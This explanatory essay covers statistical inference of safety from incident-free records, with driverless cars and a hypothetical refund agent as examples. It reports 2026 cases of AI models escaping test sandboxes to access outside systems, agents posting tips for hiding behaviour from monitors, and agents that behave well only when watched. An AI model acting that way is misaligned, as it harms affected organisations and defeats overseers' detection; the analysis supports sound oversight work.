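To represent an assessor with no prior knowledge, Littlewood and Strigini gave every rate equal weight, which amounts to setting *a* = 1 and *b* = 0. They found that making *a* and *b* as small as possible, which would seem natural, fails when there have been no incidents, because it leaves a posterior whose probabilities don't add up to one and which is useless for prediction. With *a* = 1 and *b* = 0, the formula becomes *t*₀ ÷ (*t*₀ + *t*), which is one half when *t* equals *t*₀. An assessor with no prior knowledge who wanted even odds of a billion hours without an incident would need to have seen a billion already, which is about 114,000 years.

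They admitted that this kind of ignorance is rather unrealistic, so they also worked backwards from a conclusion to the prior it would need. Suppose a system has run for 1,000 hours without failure, and the assessor wants to conclude that it has a 50% chance of running for another million without failure. One prior that gives this answer, with *a* = 0.11 and *b* = 837.2, already put the chance of a million failure-free hours at 45.8% before the test began. Other priors that give the same answer start even closer to 50%. The test therefore barely changed the assessor's confidence, nearly all of which must have come from somewhere else.

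### Conservative Bayesian inference

An assessor with good reasons for confidence may still be unable to defend a complete prior. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) applies *conservative Bayesian inference* to driverless cars. In this method, the assessor states only a few beliefs and uses the prior least favorable to the system among all those that fit them. If those beliefs are sound, the resulting confidence cannot be too high, whatever the rest of the prior should have been.

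The beliefs concern the probability of a death per mile, and there are three numbers in them. The *goal*, ε, is the rate that the engineers were trying to achieve. The *prior confidence*, θ, is the probability that they achieved it, judged before any testing on public roads. The *floor* is a rate that no car could beat, because a tyre or an engine may fail on a highway even when the software is perfect. In symbols:

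P(rate ≤ ε) = θ and P(rate ≥ floor) = 1

Infinitely many priors satisfy these conditions. Suppose the car has driven *n* miles without a death, and the company wants to claim that its rate is at most *p*, which is a less demanding figure than ε. Zhao and colleagues proved that the least favorable prior has just two possible rates. It puts all of the probability θ exactly at the goal, because of all the rates that meet the goal, that one is the least likely to produce a quiet record. The remaining 1 − θ sits a hair above *p*, because of all the rates that would make the claim false, that one is the most likely to produce a quiet record. Nothing lies between ε and *p*, since any probability there would support the claim. The company's confidence in its claim is then at least

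θ(1 − ε)ⁿ ÷ [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − *p*)ⁿ]

This is the comparison of a safe system with an unsafe one again, with the two rates chosen to make them as hard to tell apart as the beliefs allow. To find the miles needed for a confidence *c*, one solves for *n*. For small rates the answer is very nearly

*n* = ln[*c*(1 − θ) ÷ ((1 − *c*)θ)] ÷ (*p* − ε)

Zhao and colleagues took the American human death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles as *p* and a goal 100 times stricter. With 90% prior confidence in that goal, the odds that the car meets it start at 9 to 1. For 95% confidence they have to reach 19 to 1, so the record only has to multiply them by 2.1. With 10% prior confidence, it has to multiply them by 171. Zhao and colleagues gave the distances for those two cases, and their formula supplies the others:

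| Prior confidence that the car meets the goal | Miles without a death for 95% confidence that it matches human drivers |
|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 90% | 69 million |
| 95% | none |

RAND's figure for the same claim was 275 million miles, so an assessor who starts at 50% gets almost the same answer. An assessor who starts at 10% needs more miles because the method assigns the other 90% of the probability to a car only just worse than a human driver, and so small a difference takes a very long time to detect.

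The same formula works for less demanding targets. Suppose the retailer was already 90% confident that its refund agent makes at most one wrong payment in 10,000 requests. About 830 requests without a wrong payment would then be enough for 95% confidence that the rate is at most one in 1,000. The six-week pilot had 840 such requests, but would have needed 3,000 by the rule of three.

### Claims stricter than the goal

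If an assessor's only prior belief is 90% confidence that the death rate is at most the goal, ε, no number of failure-free miles will support a stricter claim. That belief doesn't specify how far below ε the rate might be, so it is consistent with a prior that puts the whole 90% exactly at ε and nothing below it. Bayes' theorem only rescales existing probabilities, so this prior still gives no chance of a rate below ε after any number of failure-free miles. To support a stricter claim, the assessor would need to add a separate prior belief about a lower rate, based on evidence from outside the record.

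Claims only slightly looser than the goal also take many miles to support, because nearly equal failure rates produce nearly equal records. With 90% prior confidence, showing that the car is within 10% of its goal would take about 69 billion failure-free miles, compared with 25 billion by the rule of three. The method requires less driving than the rule of three only when the claim is at least a third looser than the goal.

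Winkler and colleagues object to building caution into the inputs of a calculation. They want assessors to describe candidly everything they know and use the whole posterior, because caution can backfire, as it did with the newborn's test result. Zhao and colleagues share part of this worry. They warn that no prior is the worst case for every purpose, and that using the least favorable prior for one question to answer another gives a result that is too optimistic. For example, a regulator counting expected deaths needs a different calculation from one who wants 95% confidence in a limit. After the 69 million quiet miles, with 90% prior confidence, the calculation for expected deaths gives a rate of at most about 0.07 per 100 million miles, or a sixteenth of the human rate. This sounds far more reassuring than 95% confidence of matching human drivers, but both results come from the same beliefs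 and the same record.

Being candid is good advice for people who really have a complete prior, but the contrast-agent example shows how easily a curve chosen for convenience can add beliefs that nobody holds. A record with no incidents does little to correct them, so it seems safer to leave them out when deciding whether to let a vehicle onto the road.

### After one death

After a single death, the least favorable prior places the probability θ at the floor instead of the goal, because a safer car is less likely to have killed anyone. Zhao and colleagues set the floor at one death in 10¹⁵ miles. With 90% prior confidence, their formula then requires about 1.56 billion miles in total, with only that one death, to restore 95% confidence that the car matches human drivers, compared with 69 million miles before the death. The ordinary confidence bound for one incident requires about 435 million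 miles.

Much of that increase depends on the floor, which made no difference while the record was clean. If the floor were one death in 10¹² miles, the total would drop to about 920 million. It is hard to imagine good evidence for one of these floors over the other, so the 1.56 billion is best read as a sign that the original beliefs are no longer enough to determine how many miles are needed. Zhao and colleagues also worked through a record with 43 deaths, for which the method required 79 billion miles to support a slightly stricter claim, compared with 6.4 billion under a uniform prior. By then an assessor would surely have stopped believing that the goal had been met, or at least have investigated why people were dying.

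The calculation assumes that the company treats the death as bad luck and doesn't change the car. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) pointed out in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* that the earlier miles may no longer count if the company redesigns the car.

### What could justify 90% confidence

The obvious objection to the 69 million miles is that most of the confidence comes from the prior. Going from 50% to 90% confidence by driving would take 204 million miles without a death, so an assessor who starts at 90% has in effect been given three quarters of the evidence before any driving. A fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would also have a 47% chance of driving 69 million miles without a death, so the result is only as reliable as the reasons for starting at 90%.

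Those reasons are especially hard to find for a system that learned its behaviour from data. Zhao and colleagues accept that engineers cannot yet prove the design of such a system correct. They suggest that the confidence could come instead from a separate safety subsystem with a much simpler job, such as bringing the car to a safe stop. This subsystem might not need machine learning, so engineers could specify what it should do and check it by conventional methods. Prior confidence in it would depend on how many similar systems that passed similar checks turned out to have no dangerous faults after long use. Simulated driving without failures could then raise that confidence.

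Littlewood and Strigini had already considered this kind of history and were pessimistic about it. They applied the rule of succession to development methods. If a method has succeeded *n* times out of *n*, the chance that it succeeds again is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2), so eight successes out of eight would give a 90% chance. But a success here means a car that is actually 100 times safer than human drivers. Using the rule of three, showing that for just one earlier design would take about 27.5 billion miles without a death. An assessor could use a larger group of simpler systems, such as emergency brakes on trains, but would then have to argue that the new car belongs in that group.

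Formal proofs offer limited help. Littlewood and Strigini noted that proofs can contain mistakes, and that even a correct proof applies only to a description of the system and its surroundings, which may be incomplete. They thought proofs might eventually give almost complete assurance for small, well-understood problems, but in 1993 they knew of no case where one had. They also cited British nuclear guidelines that barred anyone from assuming safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands. If that limit applied to the car's backup, and every hazard the backup missed caused a death, the goal would be achievable only if the main system created a hazard less than once every 900,000 miles or so.

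The backup also has to work in the situations where the main system fails. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli concluded that, at the reliability levels life-critical systems need, experiments cannot justify the common assumption that separately written programs fail independently. Littlewood and Strigini argued that some inputs are hard, so a program is more likely than usual to fail where another has failed. If thick fog blinds both systems, a backup that misses only one in 10,000 ordinary hazards might still miss half of those the main system misses. Updating the main system can also change which hazards reach the backup, so the backup's old failure rate may not hold.

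Zhao and colleagues concede in their conclusion that how to support strong enough prior beliefs for driverless cars still needs investigation. Their method does stop the assessor from relying on beliefs beyond the stated ones. A company that claims to need only 69 million miles has to say that it was 90% sure beforehand of meeting a very strict goal, and other people can then ask why.

This is easier to answer when the goal is modest and the safeguard is simple. Between its agent and the payment system, the retailer could put a fixed check that refuses any refund larger than the original order, or any second refund on the same order. Engineers can test a few lines of ordinary code very thoroughly, and 90% confidence that the code works is a modest requirement. But the check wouldn't stop a customer who falsely claims that a parcel never arrived, so the retailer would need some other reason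 to be confident about those refunds.

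## Whether the incidents would have been seen

All the bounds calculated so far assume that a zero in the record is a true count, which is the second premise of the argument from a quiet record. The zero can be wrong because nobody noticed an incident. For example, if the retailer doesn't check with the courier, its record won't show that it refunded parcels falsely reported missing. The zero can also be right but misleading, because a supervisor stopped the system before it did any harm.

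### Correcting the upper bound

Let *p* be the incident rate that the system would have if nobody supervised it. From here on, let *c* be the share of those incidents that a supervisor prevents, and *d* the share of the remaining ones that somebody detects and records. In any one run,

chance that an incident occurs = *p* × (1 − *c*)

chance that an incident occurs and enters the record = *p* × (1 − *c*) × *d*

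A clean record limits only the second of these. Setting the chance of *n* quiet runs to 5%, as in the rule of three, gives

(1 − *p* × *d* × (1 − *c*))ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3 ÷ (*n* × *d* × (1 − *c*))

Suppose the retailer's agent has completed 3,000 runs with no recorded incident, while staff approved or rejected every refund it drafted. By the rule of three, the upper bound on its rate of bad refunds would be 0.1% if every bad refund had gone out and been discovered. If the staff stop 90% of the bad refunds, and the retailer later discovers half of those that get through, the bound on the unsupervised agent is 3 ÷ (3,000 × 0.5 × 0.1), or 2%. An agent with that rate would have drafted about 60 bad refunds. The staff would have stopped 54 of them, and the retailer would have discovered three of the other six on average, with a 5% chance of discovering none. The 3,000 runs therefore provide only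 as much evidence as 150 unsupervised and fully observed ones, and the retailer would need 60,000 supervised runs with no recorded incident to bring the bound down to 0.1%.

| Share of incidents detected (*d*) | Share the supervisor prevents (*c*) | Upper bound on the unsupervised rate after 3,000 quiet runs |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 0% | 0.2% |
| 100% | 90% | 1% |
| 50% | 90% | 2% |
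| 50% | 99% | 20% |
| 10% | 99% | about 100% |

In the last row, the record rules out almost nothing.

A value of 50% for *d* is plausible because detection takes three steps. Something has to register the event, a person has to recognise it as an incident, and somebody has to enter it in the record that the decision-maker reads. If each step succeeds 80% of the time, *d* is 0.8³, or about 51%.

An operator can estimate *d* by planting errors and counting how many its staff find. If they find all 20 of 20, *d* is at least 86% with 95% confidence, by the same reasoning that gives the rule of three. But planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones. The formula also uses the detection rate for incidents that got past the supervisor, which are probably harder to recognise than most. A refund request that fooled the reviewer may well fool the auditor too. If that lowers *d* from 50% to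 10%, the bound in the example rises from 2% to 10%.

Underestimating the share of errors that reviewers stop makes an agent look safer than it is, because some of the credit for the clean record goes to the agent instead of the reviewers. If an operator assumes that its reviewers stop half the bad refunds when they really stop 90%, it will calculate an upper bound of 0.4% on the agent's rate of bad refunds instead of 2%. If the reviewers might be stopping nearly all of them, a count of incidents alone gives no useful bound on that rate.

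### Counting interventions

A supervised record measures the person and the machine together, which is fine if the supervision will continue. If the retailer extends its agent to more shops and keeps equally attentive reviewers, it needs a bound on the supervised rate, *p* × (1 − *c*), which is 3 ÷ (*n* × *d*), or 0.2% in the example. If it drops the approval step, it needs the 2% figure, because it is removing the reviewers who prevented nine in ten incidents. The same distinction applies to robotaxis that have been driving with a safety monitor on board, as Tesla's have. *c* can also fall during the pilot if reviewers get into the habit of approving everything.

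The obvious remedy is to count interventions as well as incidents. Suppose the retailer logs every bad refund that its staff reject and every one it discovers later. The chance that a run adds an entry to the log is then *p* × (*c* + (1 − *c*) × *d*), which is 95% of *p* in the example. If 3,000 runs add no entries, the upper bound on the unsupervised rate is 0.105%, nearly as tight as the bound for an unsupervised agent under perfect observation. If they add 54 rejected refunds and no discovered losses, the best estimate of the rate is about 1.9%, even though the incident count is zero in both cases.

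Some interventions are unnecessary. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, point out that a safe outcome after a car brakes doesn't necessarily show that it needed to brake. To find out, somebody has to use data logged before the intervention to reconstruct what would have happened without it. They cite researchers who did this for automated cars on public roads and also modelled how other road users might have responded. But Salako and Muhammad warn that the answer depends on the simulation and may not be definitive.

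A rejected refund is easier to check because the draft still exists and an auditor can look up the order. If the auditor finds that only 18 of the 54 rejections were justified, the estimate falls to about 0.6%. Counting every intervention as an incident avoids this work and is more cautious, but it makes an agent with nervous reviewers look worse than the same agent with careless ones. A team could then improve its record by intervening less.

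### Incidents that companies discovered late

In 2026, several AI companies learned that their models had entered outside organisations' computer systems without authorisation weeks or months earlier. All the cases below occurred during training or testing.

On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, then searched its own cybersecurity tests for anything similar. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the search began on 23 July and covered 141,006 runs in which a model could have obtained internet access. By the next day, staff had found three incidents across six runs, the earliest from April. When Anthropic published its account on 30 July, it had reached two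 of the three affected organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

In mid-July, with about 141,000 such runs and no known incidents, the rule of three would have given an upper bound of 1 in 47,000. The review found unauthorised access in six runs, or 1 in 23,500, which is twice that bound. Four of the six came from one test scenario, so they were not all independent. The calculation failed because nobody had been looking for this kind of incident. With *d* close to zero, the corrected formula gives no bound.

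The incidents occurred in tests run with a company called Irregular, whose *Addressing Recent Incidents* gives two reasons why monitoring missed them. The incidents happened in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. The simulations were also supposed to contain attacks, so existing monitoring tools flagged most of the intended activity. If one run in 10,000 contained an incident, a tool that flagged every incident but also half of all ordinary runs would raise about 5,000 false alarms for every true one. Staff who checked 100 of those alarms would have about a 2% chance of finding the incident, so *d* for the whole process would be about 2% even though the tool itself missed nothing.

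Google's Gemini entered the systems of three companies in May, during tests by Irregular. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in late July Irregular notified the developers involved. Google said it detected the incidents in July and opened an investigation, according to The Brussels Times' *Google's Gemini accessed three external computers guessing login credentials during test*. It confirmed them publicly on 18 September, after the Wall Street Journal reported them. OpenAI and Meta had already disclosed incidents from Irregular's tests.

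OpenAI's models also accessed Australian government websites without authorisation in June, as the company acknowledged in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). One of them entered a portal for statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the timeline from documents tabled in the Australian parliament. The access took place on 19 June, Australian time, and OpenAI's security team had documented it by 12 August, after a review of billions of past training and evaluation runs. On 10 September, the company emailed the responsible agency's address for public tip-offs, and staff first saw the message a day and a half later. The government announced the breach on 24 September. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said that the government's investigation would also examine why its systems had failed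 to detect the breach, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

| Company | Access occurred | Company learned of it | How | Public learned of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | From April | 24 July | Review of past tests after OpenAI's disclosure | 30 July |
| Google | May | July | Irregular told it in late July; Google says it detected the incidents that month | 18 September |
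| OpenAI (Medicare portal) | 19 June | By 12 August | Review of past runs after the Hugging Face incident | 24 September |

These incidents happened between April and June, but at the end of June none of the three companies knew about them. An observer would have believed that the spring had been quiet, and a company asked about its record could have said so in good faith. People started to look in July, which led to a cluster of alarming announcements by late September. The same observer might then have concluded that the models had suddenly become more dangerous over the summer, although the incidents had happened earlier.

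Such delays make the most recent part of any record the least informative. Suppose an agent completes 1,000 runs a month for six months, and any incident takes two months to come to light. On the last day, incidents from the final two months would not yet have been seen, so only the first 4,000 runs count towards the bound, which is 1 in 1,333 instead of 1 in 2,000. If incidents take longer to surface than the pilot lasted, the clean record has no value yet. The operator can fix this by waiting before it decides, or by searching the logs.

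OpenAI's staff had also seen signs of trouble at least twice without treating them as an incident. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that a monitoring tool alerted the company on 27 June to suspicious activity, which responders traced to agents using an improvised message board. On-call staff decided the test didn't need to stop. An internal team had seen an agent using the board a month earlier, along with cases of agents reaching the internet without permission. When the agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI didn't know for a week, according to Fortune (2026).

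More worryingly, *d* may depend on the agents' own behaviour. Fortune (2026) reported in September that independent researchers had found more than 15,000 edits by AI agents on a little-used German programming wiki. The researchers attributed the edits, made over about two months, to OpenAI's agents. Some of the edits contained tips for hiding behaviour from human monitors. If agents conceal some of what they do, the detection rate that an operator measures with planted errors will be higher than the true rate for the incidents that matter most.

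Faster detection is possible. The UK government's AI Security Institute began a cybersecurity test on 25 July in which models from OpenAI and another developer went beyond the permitted scope. According to OpenAI (2026), the institute's security monitoring detected unusual data transfers on 28 July, and staff contained the activity within about an hour. A month with no observed incidents would be much better evidence that none occurred if systems were monitored this way than if nobody checked.

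These cases don't establish how often released products cause incidents. Anthropic and OpenAI both stress that the tests ran with reduced safeguards, and Anthropic says that the protections on its released models would have blocked the behaviour. That may be true, but it is a claim about *c* and needs its own evidence. The companies had also kept transcripts of the test runs and could search them afterwards, which is not possible in many deployments. For example, a retailer that stores only the amount of each refund would have no transcripts to search.

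### Definitions that keep a record clean

Even an incident that people have seen may be left out of the count. Operators often report only incidents that were "at fault", "reportable" or "serious", and each of these terms excludes some events. For example, a robotaxi that brakes sharply for no reason may be hit from behind. If the other driver gets the blame, a count of at-fault crashes will leave the crash out, although a better car would have avoided it.

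Suppose the system was at fault in 60% of incidents, half of those were reportable, and 40% of the reportable ones were serious. Only 12% of all incidents would then meet all three criteria. If 3,000 runs contain no serious, reportable, at-fault incident, and the operator detects everything, the upper bound on the rate of such incidents is 0.1%. For all incidents, it is 3 ÷ (3,000 × 0.12), or 0.83%. The count of zero is valid for the narrow class, but people tend to leave out the qualifiers when they repeat it.

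After Gemini breached three real companies during a security test, Google said the incidents did not require public disclosure because the model's safety mechanisms had ultimately stopped it, according to Qazinform's *Google says Gemini breached 3 companies during security test*. Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026) reported that Google also said the incidents had caused no damage and were not a case of misalignment, meaning a model acting against its developers' intentions. It is good news if the model stopped by itself. But the tests were supposed to stay within a simulated company, so the containment had failed, and anyone deciding how much freedom to give such a model would want to know both.

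The number of incidents can vary greatly with the definition. Anthropic's review found six runs with unauthorised access, which the company grouped into three incidents. It considered them closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, so a count of alignment failures might include none of them. Irregular describes its customers' disclosures as referring to a single underlying issue. Someone fixing the test environment can reasonably treat that issue as one fault, but for an organisation whose systems a model has entered, it makes little difference whether the cause was misalignment or a configuration error.

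Whether people classify an incident as "serious" also depends on what they know at the time. OpenAI wrote in its email of 10 September that its review had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials on the Medicare portal. The company's later statement, reproduced at length in IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), lists credentials among the things the model retrieved. An official who rated the severity from the email and never revisited the rating would have recorded a milder incident than the one that occurred.

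### When the log doesn't record the type of failure

A log can include every failure and still lack details that an assessor needs. Salako and Muhammad studied this problem by extending conservative Bayesian inference, the worst-case method that Zhao and colleagues used. Their example is a monitor in a driverless car that repeatedly decides whether to allow a planned manoeuvre or intervene. It can fail by intervening unnecessarily (a false positive) or by not intervening when it should (a false negative). A coarse log records only that the monitor failed, not which kind of failure it was.

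The missing detail matters only after the first failure, because until then there is nothing to label. In the main example, the assessor starts out 90% confident that the monitor makes at most about one wrong decision in 9 billion, and also believes that neither type of failure can be rarer than one in 10¹⁵. The monitor then makes about 900 billion correct decisions and one wrong one. With the coarse log, the method requires about 10 billion more correct decisions to restore 95% confidence in the claim that the clean record had supported. If the assessor takes the two types into account, the method requires about 10 trillion. A fleet of 1,000 cars, each making ten such decisions a second around the clock, would take 12 days to make 10 billion decisions and 32 years to make 10 trillion.

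The gap arises because a good monitor's failures might be nearly all of one type. Suppose the assessor believes a good monitor might fail only rarely, and almost always with false positives. Such a monitor would hardly ever produce a false negative, so observing one is strong evidence that the monitor isn't good. The assessor can't draw this conclusion from a coarse log, which doesn't record the type of failure, because the failure could have been a false positive.

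The estimate from the coarse log is too optimistic, even though the method takes the worst case at every point, because its guarantee covers only the evidence and model the assessor supplies. A model with a single kind of failure leaves out the worse possibilities. In another version, the assessor sets a minimum for the total failure rate but not for each type of failure. One failure of known type then reduces the guaranteed confidence to zero, and no number of correct decisions will restore it.

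These numbers illustrate the effect and are not estimates for a real car. Salako and Muhammad assume that the log contains every failure, so their result doesn't cover the undetected incidents discussed above. They note that uncertain counts would be a further problem. They recommend that an assessor with only a coarse log calculate the confidence for every possible combination of failure types and use the lowest. After two failures, there are three combinations: two false positives, two false negatives, or one of each. The retailer could avoid the problem by having its staff record, for each error they find, whether the agent paid a refund it should have refused or refused one it should have paid.

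## Whether repeated runs count as separate evidence

Even if a log captures every failure, an operator may learn less from it than the number of runs suggests, because many of the runs may be nearly identical. The rule of three assumes that the incident rate stays the same and that the runs are independent, meaning that at a given rate, the outcome of one run has no bearing on the next. Zhao and colleagues make both assumptions about miles of driving and warn that they may not hold, though they think the approximation is acceptable in many practical cases. The approximation can be very poor for an agent that handles the same few kinds of request all day, using a model that its supplier keeps replacing.

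### Runs built from the same template

Suppose the retailer tests its refund agent on 10,000 invented requests. Its staff write 100 templates, such as a late parcel or a wrong size, and fill each with 100 sets of names, dates and prices. If the agent mishandles the wrong-size template for one customer, it will probably mishandle it for many others, so the 100 versions count as far fewer than 100 separate tests.

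Survey statisticians have a standard correction for this, because people from the same village or household tend to give similar answers. If the runs come in clusters of *m*, and ρ is the correlation between two runs in the same cluster, then

effective sample size = *n* ÷ (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

Each run scores 1 if it contains an incident and 0 if it does not, and *v* is the variance of one score. For a cluster of *m* runs, where any two have correlation ρ, the variance of the total is *mv* from the individual runs plus *m*(*m* − 1)ρ*v* from the pairs, or *mv*(1 + (*m* − 1)ρ). Clustering therefore multiplies the variance of the observed rate by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, which reduces precision as much as dividing the number of independent runs by that factor.

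With a correlation of 0.5, the retailer has to divide its 10,000 runs by 50.5, which leaves about 198. The upper bound is then 1.5% instead of 0.03%. Writing more templates would have helped a great deal:

| Templates | Runs per template | Effective runs if ρ = 0.5 | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 | 10,000 | 0.03% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 1,818 | 0.17% |
| 100 | 100 | 198 | 1.5% |
| 10 | 1,000 | 20 | 14% |

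Repeating the same 100 templates more often would add almost no evidence, since at this correlation they can never provide more evidence than 200 independent runs. Even a correlation of 0.01 would halve the evidence from the original test.

The formula describes the precision of an observed rate, so using it when nobody has seen an incident is an approximation. Suppose the agent handles most templates perfectly but fails about half the time on a few faulty ones, which gives a correlation of about 0.5. A hundred runs of a faulty template would almost certainly expose it, so a test with no incidents limits the share of faulty templates to about 3% and the overall incident rate to about 1.5%, which matches the formula. If the templates' failure rates instead follow a beta distribution with the same correlation, the bound is only about 0.58%, because the repeats also help expose templates that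 fail occasionally. Both bounds are still far above 0.03%.

The retailer also can't estimate ρ from a record with no incidents, because there are no failures to compare. It would have to use near misses or the errors of earlier versions. This kind of clustering occurs in practice, as it did among the six runs with unauthorised access that Anthropic found in its tests.

The correction matters because the agent will receive requests that none of the templates cover. The 0.03% bound would be valid if all requests came from those 100 templates, in the same proportions.

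### One fault across a whole fleet

All the cars in a robotaxi fleet may run the same software and depend on the same control centre, so a single event can affect hundreds of them at once. On 20 December 2025, a power cut darkened traffic lights across nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo (2026) reported to the state's public utilities commission that 829 of its vehicles operated in the affected area between noon and 11 pm. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that counted as needing outside help, or almost two per vehicle. More than 96% of these stops ended with the car driving on by itself, and Waymo notes that some were due to ordinary congestion or other causes.

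The cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, though they sometimes ask remote staff to confirm that it is safe to proceed, and wait for an answer. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says that they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and that the confirmation procedure had worked during smaller power cuts. It worked again for the first few hours. At about 5 pm, requests began to rise well above their usual volume, the staff fell behind, and some cars stood waiting at intersections. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 pm.

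A queue behaves differently once demand exceeds capacity. Suppose 20 remote staff take 30 seconds per request, so they can answer 40 a minute in total. At 30 requests a minute, most cars get a prompt answer. At 50, the backlog grows by ten every minute, and after half an hour a new request waits seven and a half minutes. Thousands of successful crossings below the limit provide almost no evidence about what happens above it. Waymo had designed the procedure for its early deployment and said afterwards that it was refining the procedure to match its current scale, so growth had apparently made the precaution less suitable.

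The company also cited more than 100 million miles of fully autonomous driving. Those miles are good evidence about hazards that cars meet separately, such as a cyclist in a blind spot. But evidence about city-wide power cuts grows only with the number of power cuts. If a fleet had gone through ten power cuts without blocking the streets, the 95% upper bound on the chance of it blocking them in the next one would still be 26%, and that bound would apply only to power cuts of a similar size.

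*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) describes the same evening from the city's side and reports problems that a count of crashes per mile would have left out. The agency identified 42 reported incidents involving driverless vehicles, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A stationary Waymo car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Emergency dispatchers made 31 calls to the company's hotline for first responders and spent more than two and a half hours on them, mostly on hold. An earlier warning came in June, when five calls to the hotline during another emergency took 38 minutes and brought no effective response.

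Waymo has since added an alert for sudden rises in requests about dark signals and a way to tell its cars that an area has lost power. It told the commission that the event raised no safety issue for the commission's current rulemaking. The city disagreed, arguing that "systemic risk increases as vehicle volume increases", and asked for emergency plans that companies test in joint exercises. Such exercises also seem a sensible way to address the statistical problem, because they could provide evidence about the repairs before the next large power cut.

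The Chinese technology company Baidu had a larger failure on 31 March 2026, when its Apollo Go robotaxis stopped in the middle of roads in Wuhan. Police began receiving calls at 8:57 pm, according to Caixin Global's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). A traffic officer said at least 100 cars were affected, according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say*. Police reported no injuries, but local media said some passengers had been stuck for nearly two hours. Singh's *Robotaxi chaos in China as Baidu cars stall mid-traffic after system glitch* reports that by the time of the outage the service had driven more than 300 million kilometres, over 190 million of them without a safety driver.

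Independent faults could not plausibly have caused this. In a fleet of 1,000 cars that each spend 0.1% of their time stalled for unrelated reasons, an average of one car would be stalled at any moment, and the chance of finding 100 stalled together would be practically zero. *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a commentary on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, attributed the stoppage to lost contact with Baidu's cloud platform, which triggered a rule that makes a car stop where it is to minimise risk. Stopping may be reasonable for one car in difficulty, but it is a poor response when 100 cars do it at the same time on main roads. The commentary's explanation is not an official finding. In early September, FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) reported that Baidu had still not published the cause or its repairs, although the service had restarted in some outlying districts.

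For a fault in a shared system, the relevant exposure is how long the system has been running. Three years without a fleet-wide stoppage give an upper bound of about one a year, whether the fleet has ten cars or 1,000. Adding cars increases total mileage quickly but does not lower that bound, and it makes each stoppage block more roads. The Chinese authorities seem to have viewed the failure as more than a local problem. S&P Global's *Mainland China halts new Level 4 robo-taxi licenses* reports that they suspended new licences for autonomous vehicles, and a draft national standard described in the Chinese commentary would require cars to cope by themselves when they lose contact with remote staff.

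### A rate that changes

If the incident rate changes during a record, the rule of three bounds the average rate, which may be very different from the current one. For an agent that has completed 9,000 runs on one model and 1,000 on its replacement, all without an incident, the bound on the average rate is 0.03%. The bound for the replacement alone is 0.3%. A retailer with 20 requests a day and a new model every three weeks would collect 420 runs per model, so it couldn't get the bound below about 0.7% without assuming that some evidence from earlier versions applies to the current one.

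Zhao and colleagues calculated how much carries over for a car. They began with the car from their earlier example, whose 69 million miles without a death were just enough to support the claim that it matched human drivers. The distance that a new version needs for the same claim depends on how sure the assessor is that the update made the car no more dangerous:

| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Further miles without a death |
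|---|---|
| 100% | none |
| 99% | 19 million |
| 80% | 170 million |

At 80%, the new version needs more miles than the old one did, because the assessor's 90% prior confidence in the safety goal applied to the old version. The assessor's only belief about the new version is a weaker one about how it compares with the old.

A longer record for the old version can't make up for this. The remaining doubt is that the old version was nearly perfect and the new one is slightly too dangerous, and a clean record for the old version is what we would expect if that were true. By Zhao and colleagues' formula, an assessor who is 80% sure that the update did no harm can never be more than 78% confident in the new version before it has driven any miles. The assessor would have to be at least 95.5% sure to avoid any new driving. Beyond a certain point, further clean miles by the old version even increase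 the distance that the new one must drive.

The rate can also change while the software stays the same. Suppose a certain wording gets an undeserved refund half the time, but nobody tries it during a pilot of 3,000 requests. The retailer correctly calculates an upper bound of 0.1% for the customers it had. If one request in 50 later uses that wording, the agent will pay out wrongly on 1% of requests. Fraudsters have little reason to study an agent that handles a few small refunds a day, so the attacks may begin only after the retailer, having seen none, has expanded what the agent may do. They would also come in clusters, because people repeat and share whatever works.

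The retailer could pay testers to attack the agent during the pilot. If 300 separate attempts all failed, that would suggest that such attempts succeed at most about 1% of the time. But testers can only try the methods they think of, and real attackers will keep looking for others.

Ordinary users change their habits too. Suppose an office agent deletes the wrong file once in 100,000 simple tasks and once in 500 complicated ones. If 1% of its tasks are complicated, the overall rate is about 1 in 33,000. A few months without an incident help persuade the staff to trust it with more complicated tasks, which rise to 20% of the total. The rate is then about 1 in 2,450, nearly 14 times higher, although neither the agent nor its permissions have changed.

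### Behaviour that depends on being watched

The hardest case is a system that behaves well only because somebody is watching or because it has no chance to behave badly. Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 10% chance that an agent would misuse its access whenever it could do so unnoticed. If every run in the pilot is visibly supervised, a safe agent and an unsafe one are both certain to finish it without an incident. Since the result is equally likely either way, the probability stays at 10%, whether the pilot lasts for 100 runs or 100 million.

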